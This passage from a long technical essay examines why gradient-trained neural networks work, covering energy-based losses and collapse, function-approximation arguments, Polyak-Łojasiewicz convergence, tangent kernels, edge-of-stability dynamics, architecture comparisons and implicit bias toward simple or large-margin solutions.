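In the first design, a network with 20 hidden units computes a prediction from X, and the energy is the distance between the prediction and Y. For a given X, the graph of energy against Y is a V with fixed slopes, and training can only slide it sideways. Moving its lowest point to the right answer automatically raises the energy of wrong answers, so training succeeded.

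The second design passes X through one network and Y through another, each with ten outputs, and the energy is the distance between the two lists of outputs. A designer might want this because it lets several answers have low energy at once, as when either "mouse" or "bird" could follow "the cat ate the". Training with the same loss failed because both networks learned to ignore their inputs and produce the same constant outputs, which gave every answer to every question an energy of zero. CBLL's *Energy-Based Models*, a web page from LeCun's laboratory with animations of the experiment, explains that the loss lowers the energy at the training examples but nothing keeps it high elsewhere.

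Two other losses fixed the problem without changing the design. The square-square loss adds a penalty when the lowest energy among the wrong answers falls below a set margin. An answer counts as wrong if it is more than a certain distance from the right one. Negative log-likelihood pushes up the energy of every answer with a force proportional to its current probability, but pulls the right answer's energy down harder.

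| Design | Loss | Wrong answers that training raises | Energy surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Energy of the right answer | All, because the V has a fixed shape | Correct after 39 passes |
| Two networks | Energy of the right answer | None | Flat after 9 passes |
| Two networks | Square-square | The most tempting one | Correct after 34 passes |
| Two networks | Negative log-likelihood | All, the most probable ones hardest | Correct after 11 passes |

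Normalization makes training raise the energy of wrong answers automatically, because probabilities sum to one and the right answer's probability can rise only if the total probability of the others falls. In the softmax example, a gradient step lowers the energy of the right answer and raises the energy of both wrong ones, with the larger increase going to the more probable one.

Negative log-likelihood needed fewer training passes, but each step took more computation. LeCun and colleagues approximated the sum over answers with 20 evenly spaced values of Y, so each step needed gradients at 20 points. The square-square loss needed gradients at only two points, plus the computation to find the wrong answer with the lowest energy. Margin losses can also stop adjusting the energies once the right answer's energy is far enough below that of the wrong answer. This saves computation, but the resulting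 energies can't be interpreted as relative probabilities.

The collapse shows that the five premises are not enough and that the argument also needs one about the loss. The flexible design could express the right function, and gradient descent found a very low loss, but the result was useless because a low loss didn't imply a correct ranking. LeCun and colleagues give a sufficient condition: of the energy arrangements the network can produce, at least one that puts the right answer ahead by the margin must have a lower loss than every one that doesn't. Negative log-likelihood meets this condition, and so do several losses with no probabilistic origin. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training needs some contrast between right and wrong answers and that normalization is a convenient source of it, but it gives no reason to think the contrast has to come from probabilities.

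### The function-approximation essay and its critics

In their conference paper *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, LeCun and Huang (2005) take gradient descent for granted and consider only what to apply it to, as a review with the same title points out. In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (2024), the programmer Zack M. Davis tries to describe what gradient descent itself produces. Davis replaces the usual vocabulary with literal descriptions, calling a neural network a "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximator". On this account, deep learning is a way of fitting curves to pairs of inputs and outputs.

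The essay argues against the view, common in debates about AI risk, that training tries to instil the loss in the network as a goal. Davis starts with the simplest case of curve fitting, where a straight line fitted by least squares doesn't contain a representation of squared error. The loss only determined how the choice of line responded to the data, and Davis sees no reason to expect a curve with more pieces to be different.

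The main example is a program that learned to play Atari games in 2013. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much each action will add to the score, counting later gains at a discount. The original method kept these estimates in a table with a row for every situation. That is impossible when situations vary continuously, so the program's developers replaced the table with a network, which could give similar estimates for similar situations. The estimates aren't probabilities, and the program usually takes the action with the highest one. The example fits the first and fifth premises well. But Davis doesn't argue against probability. The essay lists both squared error and negative log-likelihood as popular ways to measure error, without further comment.

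Several readers objected in the comments that the description applies to too many things to be informative. One pointed out that every program is a list of bits, but knowing this doesn't help us understand what programs can do. The points on a curve could encode algorithms, so a fitted function could in principle represent error minimization or anything else. Another reader complained that "function approximation" doesn't explain how a network computes its function. A network that plays chess well probably looks ahead at possible moves in some way, but the term doesn't convey this because it also covers a straight line. Davis had conceded part of the point in the essay, writing that functions are so general that we can't rule out an agent inside one.

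These objections are strong against using the label to reassure people about AI risk. They are weaker against the argument about probability, because its first premise is only that training works without anyone having to assign meanings to hidden units. That premise would hold even if the units came to represent definite things without any designer intending it.

Other comments bear on the argument, particularly its fourth premise. One reader remarked that a polynomial with seven billion coefficients, fitted naively, would give bad results, and credited deep learning's success to built-in safeguards against overfitting, such as randomly switching off units during training. Whether or not that explanation is right, the comparison shows that being an adjustable function isn't enough to get good results. Another reader argued that function approximation predicts nothing about new inputs without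 some measure of which functions count as simple, and that nobody has found a measure that works. Networks have done well at predicting how proteins fold, but they have difficulty finding the few bits that determine a noisy yes-or-no answer, which sounds much easier. Davis calls good performance on new inputs the big empirical surprise of the previous decade, so the essay treats the fourth premise as an observed fact and doesn't explain it.

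### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun still rejects probabilistic models but now favours a different way to prevent collapse. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, he advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models for energy-based ones, and contrastive methods for regularized ones. Contrastive methods raise the energy of selected wrong answers, as the square-square loss does. Regularized methods instead add a penalty that a collapsed network can't avoid.

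LeCun gives the reasons in an interview in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He explains that a distribution over the next word is easy to produce because the number of words is finite, but a distribution over the next frame of a video is mathematically intractable, and most of the detail in the frame is unpredictable anyway. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers that can leave out unpredictable detail, and a second network predicts the next frame's list from the current one. The prediction error is the energy. Collapse is again the main difficulty, because an encoder that produces the same list for every frame makes perfect prediction trivial.

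*A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, shows how much depends on the added penalties. One penalizes any number in the list that varies too little across examples, and another penalizes numbers that duplicate each other. The paper's navigation system, which plans a route between two rooms, also needs a term that trains the network to work out from two consecutive lists which action was taken. The system reached its goal in 97% of trials with all the terms, but in only 1% without the action term. Removing either of the two penalties lowered the success rate by about 50 percentage points.

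The penalties also need careful weighting. In a test on small photographs in ten categories, a simple classifier using the encoder's output labeled 90% of the images correctly with the best weights for one version, and 10% with the worst, which is no better than guessing. Cross-entropy prevents this kind of collapse without extra weights to tune, which is a practical advantage when normalization takes little compute.

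Terver and colleagues also use probability as a tool. An alternative penalty, which did slightly better on the photographs, pushes the encoder's outputs toward a bell-curve distribution. The route planner samples possible sequences of actions and weights each by e^(−energy), the numerator of the Gibbs formula. Neither step requires the energies to be correct probabilities. The experiments are small, designed to run on a single graphics processor within a few hours, so they show that the approach can work but not that it beats probabilistic training on harder problems. LeCun accepts that generative prediction "works great" for text, and told Manyika that its success there was a surprise.

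## Why does gradient descent find good fits in so many architectures?

The third premise of the argument is that gradient descent reaches low values of the loss, which are worth reaching if the loss is well chosen. In practice it usually does, even in networks that use very different operations, although classical optimization theory gives two reasons to expect failure.

### Two reasons to expect failure

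One reason is the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if, for any two settings of the parameters, the loss at the midpoint is no higher than the average of the losses at the two ends. Going downhill on a convex loss can't end in the wrong place, because any point with zero slope is a lowest point. Even a tiny two-layer network lacks this property. Take a network with one input, always equal to 1, one hidden unit without an activation, two weights and a target of 1. Its output is w₁w₂, and half the squared error is

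L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 0.5 at their midpoint, (0, 0). It also rises between nearby solutions, because the solutions form a curve, w₁w₂ = 1, and a straight line between any two points on the same branch leaves the curve. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that this is normal when a network has more parameters than training examples. In a 2023 note in the online notebook *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), the statistician Cosma Shalizi finds the success of gradient descent on such losses surprising and suspects that the problem has a lot of hidden structure.

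The other reason is computational. Finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit, and *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that two units are hard to train even when a perfect fit exists. Those proofs need data with many input dimensions, but *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that two are enough. The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which variables are arranged in groups of three and exactly one variable in each group must be true. It then places data points so that any network that fits them must form flat-topped ridges, each made from four ReLU units and able to point in only a few directions. The direction of a ridge encodes a choice in the puzzle, so anyone who could always find a perfect fit quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

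Photographs and text don't encode logic puzzles, so a worst-case proof has little bearing on them. The proof also assumes fewer hidden units than data points. With at least as many units as points, an exact fit exists unless identical inputs have different targets. Much of the theory of why training works therefore starts from networks with more parameters than examples.

### Fast training without convexity

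In 1963 Polyak proposed a condition that guarantees fast training without requiring convexity. It is a special case of an inequality that Łojasiewicz published in the same year, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, showed that it is weaker than the main conditions researchers had used for this purpose over the previous 25 years. For a loss whose lowest possible value is zero, it requires

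½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL,

where ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squares of all the slopes and μ is a positive constant. The surface can bend in any way as long as it has no flat spot above zero.

The guarantee takes three lines to derive. Suppose the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Then a step of size η changes the loss to at most

L − η‖∇L‖² + ½βη²‖∇L‖².

If η is no larger than 1/β, the last term is at most half the middle one, so the new loss is at most L − ½η‖∇L‖². By Polyak's condition, ½η‖∇L‖² is at least ημL. Each step therefore multiplies the loss by 1 − ημ or less, and after t steps

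L_t ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ L₀.

With ημ = 0.01, the loss falls at least a thousandfold in 688 steps.

The two-weight network satisfies the condition almost everywhere. Its slopes are (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁, so

½‖∇L‖² = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²) = (w₁² + w₂²)L.

At each point, the condition holds with μ = w₁² + w₂². Suppose gradient descent starts at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5, with a step size of 0.1. Because μ starts at 1 and grows along the path, each step removes at least a tenth of the current loss. This guarantees a loss of at most 0.174 after ten steps, and the actual loss is 0.030.

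At the origin, μ is zero, so the guarantee no longer applies. Both slopes are zero there, although the loss is 0.5. The origin is a saddle, where the loss falls if the two weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Gradient descent that starts at exactly (0.5, −0.5) slowly approaches the origin and never escapes. From (0.01, 0.01) it escapes, but the first step lowers the loss by only 0.004%, and the weights take about 40 steps to reach 0.5.

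A popular explanation of why training rarely gets stuck is that nearly all points with zero gradient are saddle points, where the loss still curves downward in some direction. At a local minimum, the loss has to curve upward in every direction. If each direction were independently equally likely to curve up or down, a zero-gradient point in a network with 1,000 parameters would be a local minimum with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Real directions aren't independent, and descent from a saddle point can be very slow, so this argument makes getting trapped seem unlikely but doesn't establish how low the loss will get. Polyak's condition gives a convergence rate, if one can show that a network satisfies it.

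Liu and colleagues found where μ comes from in a general network. Let J be a table with a row for each of the n training examples and a column for each of the m parameters, whose entries are the slopes of the network's output on that example with respect to that parameter. Multiplying J by its transpose gives an n-by-n table K, the tangent kernel. Each entry of K measures how far a step that changes the output on one example also moves the output on another. If F lists the outputs and y the targets, then for half the squared error

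½‖∇L‖² = ½(F − y)ᵀK(F − y) ≥ λL,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, the least that K stretches any pattern of errors. So μ can be λ. In the two-weight network there is one example, and K is the single number w₁² + w₂².

With fewer parameters than examples, K always has a zero eigenvalue, so the condition can't hold for every possible set of targets. With more parameters than examples, Liu and colleagues expect the bad points to form a set with m − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space, a gap that grows by one with each added parameter. For two weights and one example, the only bad point in the plane is the origin.

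They also proved that a sufficiently wide network satisfies the condition, with high probability, in a region around its random starting point large enough to contain the whole path to a solution. But the required width is enormous and, apart from logarithmic factors, grows in proportion to R^(6h + 2), where R is the radius of the region and h is the number of hidden layers. With ten hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies the required width by 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Most proofs of fast convergence also have restrictive conditions, according to *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025). They need infinitely small steps, infinite width, special starting weights or squared loss.

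Large language models have billions of parameters, but they train on so much text that no exact fit may exist. For this case, Liu and colleagues use a weaker condition that must hold only while the loss is above some threshold. This is enough to prove that the loss falls quickly to that threshold. They conjecture that many large networks meet the condition until training stops, but a conjecture about the path of training is close to restating the third premise.

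### What very wide networks leave out

In a very wide network, many weights share the work of changing the output, so each needs to move only slightly. In the limit of infinite width with the usual starting weights, K stays constant during training. It is then called the neural tangent kernel, and the network behaves like its own linear approximation around the starting point:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

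where θ lists the parameters and θ₀ their starting values. This function can be very complicated in x, but it is linear in the parameters, so the squared loss is convex again.

Each training step then multiplies the list of errors by I − ηK, where I is the identity matrix. For two similar photographs, K might have 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. If the outputs on both are too high by the same amount, each step with η = 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.81. If one is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the factor is 0.99. After 20 steps, 1.5% of the first kind of error remains, compared with 82% of the second. The network therefore learns what the photographs have in common much faster than it learns to tell them apart. Since the architecture determines K, it also determines which functions training fits quickly.

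This is the most complete proof of the third premise, but it applies to networks that barely change their features. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that in this limit the values of the hidden units on any given input stay almost the same during training. The network fits the data by recombining its random initial features, which in effect makes it a kernel method. Networks normally change their features during training, so the kernel theory often predicts that they will need far more data than they do.

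Whether a network trains in what researchers call the lazy or the rich regime depends on the scale of its output. Simon and colleagues show this with a well-known experiment in which a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with only three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 30, training is lazy: the weights hardly move, because tiny changes are enough to reduce the loss. When the output is multiplied by 0.1, training is rich: the weights have to grow, and they cluster around the directions of the smaller network's three units. In very wide networks, dividing the final layer's starting weights by the width (say, 10,000) instead of by its square root (100) produces the rich regime.

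The kernel picture is still of some use, since there is some evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear. The rich limit also has a practical use. If designers scale the starting weights and step sizes so that features keep changing at every width, the best step size for a small transformer is nearly the best for a much wider one, so they can tune the small model and copy the setting. Simon and colleagues regard it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features, but no general theory solves their training exactly.

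### Steps that should be too large

The proof from Polyak's condition requires small steps, but real training usually uses larger ones. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature S, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the parameter's displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the parameter jumps from side to side and lands farther from the bottom each time. The earlier one-parameter example had a curvature of 5, so it failed with a step size of 0.5 because any step size above 0.4 is too large.

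The curvature of a network's loss depends on direction, and its largest value is called the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that the sharpness rises to 2/η and then stays around that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly, although one would expect successful training to keep the sharpness below 2/η.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tracked this closely in a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images. They trained it on part of a standard set of small photographs, using squared error and a step size of 0.01, so the threshold was 200. When the sharpness passed 200, at around step 2,900, the weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature. The swings grew until the loss rose, then the sharpness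 dropped below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated for the rest of training.

The two-weight network shows why large swings reduce the sharpness. At a solution, its sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is lowest when the weights are equal in size. If e is the error w₁w₂ − 1, one step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²e². Overshooting and undershooting both make the weights more equal because e is squared. With η = 0.5, the threshold is 4. The table starts close to a solution that is too sharp. Its last column gives the sharpness of the solution with the same imbalance as the current weights.

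| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | Sharpness of matching solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 0.31 | 0.057 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.03 | 0.441 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 0.008 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 1.59 | 0.62 | 0.0001 | 2.9 |

The loss rises almost ninetyfold before it collapses. Very small steps from the same starting point would have settled at the sharp solution.

Larger networks have a similar mechanism. When the weights swing around an average position, the ordinary pull toward the valley floor points one way and then the other, and cancels out. The next term in the expansion of the gradient depends on the square of the displacement, so it points the same way on both sides of the valley, toward lower sharpness. Cohen and colleagues turned this into an equation for the average position w̄, which they call the central flow. With a single sharp direction it is

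dw̄/dt = −η[∇L(w̄) + ½σ²∇S(w̄)],

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The first term reduces the loss and the second reduces the sharpness, with σ² just large enough to keep S from exceeding 2/η. In several practical architectures, the central flow accurately predicted the smoothed loss curve over long stretches of training. The loss at the average position falls steadily even while the measured loss jumps about.

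Their derivation was informal, and theorists have since tried to make it more rigorous. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as a formal limit for valleys whose walls are much steeper than their floors. *Edge Flow* (2026) offers a different equation that also reproduces the individual spikes in the loss, and criticizes rod flow, an earlier rival by Regis and Chewi, for missing the moment when the swings first stabilize. In November, Regis and Chewi corrected an error in rod flow in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), and the new version follows training through that transition.

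Regis and Chewi also worked out how rod flow relates to central flow. The weights flip sides at every step, the size of the swings changes more slowly, and the average position drifts more slowly still. Rod flow averages over only the flips, while central flow also averages over the changes in swing size. They extended both models to Adam, an optimizer commonly used for language models.

This work uses only derivatives of the loss to explain why training can continue after steps that should make it diverge. But it covers training on the full data set at every step, and there is less theory for the usual method of training on small random batches. Researchers also haven't explained why the sharpness keeps rising in realistic networks. The equations don't imply that training ends at a low loss.

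### Low losses are not the lowest

Training the same network from different random starting weights usually gives similar losses. The online post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* argues that this doesn't show that every run has found the best weights. If each run learns each of many independent patterns with some probability, the number learned will be similar from run to run by the law of large numbers. With 10,000 patterns and a 70% chance of learning each, a run would learn about 7,000, give or take 50. Every run would then have a similar loss while missing about 3,000 patterns that the network could have learned.

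The post cites experiments that remove most of a trained network's connections and retrain the rest. By the post's account, the smaller network does much worse when retrained from new random weights than from its original ones, which suggests that training from a random start does not find the best weights. The post makes an exception for training loss in networks with far more parameters than training examples, where proofs such as Liu and colleagues' apply.

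The post also argues that how easily gradient descent can reach a solution matters as much as how low the solution's loss is. If two craters in the loss landscape are equally deep, gradient descent will reach one at the end of a long valley from far more starting points than an isolated one. It can build a complicated structure if each part lowers the loss by itself, but it will rarely find one whose parts help only in combination. The post gives no measurements of its own, but its account fits the third premise well enough, because a network needs a low loss to be useful, not the lowest possible loss.

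### Convolutions against attention

Image recognition is the best test of how little the architecture matters, because two very different designs are used for it. A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights across the image, so each unit in the early layers responds to a small neighbourhood. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, in which each patch gathers information from all the others in proportions that the network computes from the patches' contents.

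Convolutional networks can match transformers on images at similar sizes, although transformers seemed at first to have a clear advantage. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reported that the model matched ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, with a quarter to half of the computation. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) then showed that a modernized convolutional network did as well as or better than Swin, a leading transformer design, at similar sizes. This left open whether convolutional networks would fall behind with much more data and compute.

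In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this by training convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images. They then trained the networks further on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, and compared their accuracy with published results for transformers. Compute is given in thousands of core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and the transformers' compute is estimated by timing their original code.

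| Model | Design | Pre-training compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

An extra technique during the final training raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformers trained on a smaller version of the same image collection and the NFNets were optimized for the chips used and run less well on others. Even so, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point with similar compute is far from the earlier claim of a two- to fourfold saving in compute. The NFNets' loss on unseen images also fell along a roughly straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, as it does for transformers trained on text.

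Most deep networks have normalization layers, which rescale the values inside the network to keep a standard average and spread. NFNets have no such layers, and their designers instead limit the size of each gradient step when the gradient becomes too large. More recently, researchers have trained transformers without normalization by passing the values through an S-shaped curve that limits their size. Both methods still keep the numbers under control, so that control seems to matter more than the particular layer.

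Networks can also work without convolution or attention. Smith and colleagues cite MLP-Mixer, a 2021 image model made of ordinary fully connected layers, to support their view that compute and data matter most once a model is sensibly designed. Different designs can reach similar quality and even learn almost the same function. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment with diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise. Given the same starting noise, a transformer and a convolutional network produced nearly identical pictures.

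For text, the main alternative to the transformer is the state-space model, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. These models also train well by gradient descent, but no choice of weights would let one repeat every arbitrarily long text exactly, because a fixed number of bits can't record it. Attention gives a transformer access to the original text instead. The state-space model's limit is a failure of the second premise, which concerns what a network can express.

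The choice of optimizer matters more for text than it might appear from these comparisons. The NFNets trained with plain stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, which carries over part of each previous step. Simon and colleagues report that in language models, optimizers such as Adam and Muon consistently do better than the plain method, and that nobody has fully explained why. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, based on how large its recent gradients have been. Cohen and colleagues analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that it adapts its steps to the local curvature and also moves toward regions where it can take larger steps. These optimizers still use only derivatives, so they satisfy the first premise, but the claim that gradient descent fits almost anything has to count them as gradient descent.

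### What trainable designs have in common

Smith and colleagues define a "sensibly designed" model in a footnote as one that can express enough functions and through which gradients pass stably. Stable gradients are hard to achieve in a deep network because each layer multiplies the signal, and even a modest factor compounds to an extreme one over many layers.

The scale of the starting weights helps control the size of values and gradients. A unit that adds 1,000 inputs of typical size 1, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size 1, gives a value of typical size √1000, or about 32. After ten such layers, the values are around 10¹⁵. If the weights have typical size 1/√1000 instead, the values stay near 1 at every layer. Gradients travel back through the same weights, so they would explode or stay steady in the same way.

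Residual paths help gradients reach the early layers of a deep network because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. In a chain of 50 ordinary layers, each with a slope of 0.5, the end-to-end slope is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so the first layer receives almost no gradient. If each layer instead divides its result by 50 and adds it to its input, each layer's slope becomes 1.01 and the end-to-end slope is about 1.64. The choice of divisor is still unsettled. Simon and colleagues note that dividing by the depth and dividing by its square root lead real transformers to different solutions.

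Activation functions need similar care. The slope of the logistic function is never above 0.25, so ten logistic layers shrink the gradient at least a millionfold unless large weights compensate. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 whenever the unit is active. Polynomial activations can make values grow too fast. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so 30 layers of squaring turn 3 into a number with about 512 million digits.

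*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that, under standard conjectures, even finding the sign of one exact derivative is intractable in the worst case for deep networks with polynomial activations of degree 2 or more. This holds even if all the values inside the network stay small. For ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, computing the exact gradient takes only polynomial time. The result qualifies the first premise, because a derivative can exist and still be impractical to compute. It doesn't describe ordinary training failures, since computers round their numbers, and the paper also shows that rounding every activation to a fixed number of bits makes the calculation fast again.

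### Engineers keep the designs that train

Researchers arrived at all the architectures in these comparisons through a long process of trial and error. Suppose engineers try 100 designs, find that five train well, and publish those five. Readers would then see gradient descent succeed in every published architecture, although it failed in 95 of the 100 designs. Researchers also tune each design before reporting its results. Smith and colleagues, for example, chose a separate step size for each length of training. We therefore can't infer from the published record how often gradient descent would succeed in a differentiable system picked at random. The calculations above suggest that it would rarely succeed in deep ones.

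This objection defeats the claim that gradient descent can fit useful functions in any differentiable system. Restricting the claim to "suitable" systems makes it circular unless we can identify those systems without waiting to see which ones train. An engineer can partly do this before training by measuring whether values and gradients keep a reasonable size from layer to layer and, on a small problem, whether the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is well above zero. Any wide, deep network without normalization fails the first check if its random weights have size 1, whatever the data. Passing both checks doesn't guarantee success, because gradient descent fails to learn some simple functions even in networks that can express them.

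The selection is less of a problem for the argument about probability. These checks measure only the sizes of numbers and slopes, so an engineer can run them without deciding what any hidden unit represents. Through trial and error, designers chose convolutions, attention and plain fully connected layers because they worked. If useful training required hidden units to have a consistent probabilistic meaning, that process should have favoured architectures that provide one instead.

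But engineers have selected losses as well as architectures, and cross-entropy is one of the losses they kept. Comparing architectures that share a probabilistic loss can't show whether that loss helps explain their success. The vision transformer that Cohen and colleagues followed is some evidence that such a loss isn't essential for optimization. It trained on squared error, whose probabilistic justification assumes bell-curve noise, which makes little sense for labels such as "cat" and "ship". The swings, the drop in sharpness and the long-run fall in the loss still occurred.

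## Why do the fitted functions work on new data?

A network can reach zero training loss and still be useless on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, replaced every label with a random one, and trained several standard networks on the result without changing any settings. The table gives accuracies without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

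| Network | Parameters | New images, true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. They had more than enough weights to memorize the labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For these photographs that is about 102,000 weights, and every network in the table had more than ten times as many.

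Only the labels differed between the two conditions, so neither the architecture, the optimizer nor the loss can by itself explain good performance on new data. The experiment also separates the argument's third premise from its fourth. Training was easy even when there was nothing to learn, so whatever makes training easy can't explain why the result is useful.

The older explanation was that a network works on new data because it can express only a limited set of functions. If the set is small enough for the amount of data, every function in it has similar error rates on old and new examples. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this explanation cannot be defended by saying that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the set, because a small set of reachable functions could not have fitted the random labels.

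The safeguards don't account for much of the success either, as one reader of Davis's essay suggested. Inception's accuracy was 89.1% with two of them and 85.8% without. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a larger version fell from 77.8% to 59.8% when Zhang and colleagues removed all of them. That drop is substantial, but 59.8% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Memorizing noise can sometimes teach a network something useful. A follow-up, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), reports that training on random labels first can help a network learn real ones afterward, although it can also hurt when the later layers become too specialized.

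### How gradient descent chooses among perfect fits

When many functions fit the examples equally well, training has to settle on one. Researchers call its tendency to favour some of them implicit bias. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only example is that inputs of 1 and 2 should give 5. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

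(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2),

so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent goes to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and converges to (1, 2). This is the solution nearest the origin. Its squared length is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0), although the loss contains no penalty for length.

The choice of weights affects predictions. For inputs of 1 and 0, the weights (1, 2) predict 1 and (5, 0) predict 5. The weights that gradient descent reaches also depend on where it starts. From (2, −1), where the model's output is again 0, it ends at (3, 1).

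Zhang and colleagues explain why this holds for linear models. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, these steps can reach only one perfect fit, the one with the shortest weight vector. They computed this solution for a kernel method on handwritten digits, and it misclassified only 1.2% of new images. But a shorter weight vector does not reliably mean fewer errors on new data. When they first passed the images through a standard filter, the error rate halved, even though the length of the weight vector rose from 220 to 390.

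Cross-entropy, also called the logistic loss when there are two categories, leads to a different choice. If a linear classifier can separate the categories perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, without ever reaching zero. The weights therefore keep growing, while their direction converges. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) credits Soudry and colleagues with proving that gradient descent converges to a large-margin solution. For a linear classifier, this is the boundary whose distance from the nearest training example is as large as possible.

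Take a classifier that answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and two examples, (2, 0) and (0, 1), that should both get "yes". Starting from zero, the first step moves the weights in the direction (2, 1), because the first example has the larger input. That boundary passes within 0.45 of the second example. As the weights grow, the loss on the first example shrinks faster, and the second example contributes more and more of the gradient. In the limit of small steps, and using e^(−score) in place of the logistic loss to keep the algebra short, the weights after time t are

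w₁ = ½ ln(1 + 4t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t).

The ratio of the weights slowly approaches 1 : 2. At that ratio, both examples are 0.89 from the boundary, the largest possible margin. After 10,000 steps of size 0.1 with the logistic loss itself, the weights are about 4.1 and 6.9.

The logistic loss and e^(−score) have the same limit because both fall off exponentially. Only the logistic loss is the negative logarithm of a normalized probability, so this advantage of cross-entropy doesn't depend on its probabilistic meaning. The growing weights even work against calibration by pushing the predicted probabilities of the training labels toward 1.

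### Most parameter settings compute simple functions

These results concern linear models, and the preference for simple functions in deep networks may have a different cause. For example, a unit might output "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and "no" otherwise, where the inputs are 0 or 1 and each of w₁, w₂ and b is −1, 0 or 1. There are 27 settings of w₁, w₂ and b, and 16 possible rules for assigning "yes" or "no" to the four input pairs. Only two of those rules ignore the inputs, "always yes" and "always no", but 16 of the 27 settings compute one of them.

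Now suppose the training data label both (0, 0) and (1, 0) "no". Four rules fit these examples. Of the 15 settings that compute one of those rules, 12 compute "always no". Someone who drew settings at random until one fitted would get this rule, the simplest of the four, 80% of the time without using gradients.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in ten-layer networks with seven on-off inputs. These inputs form 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules. They measured a rule's complexity by how well its list of 128 answers compresses, and drew random parameters 100 million times to see which rules came up.

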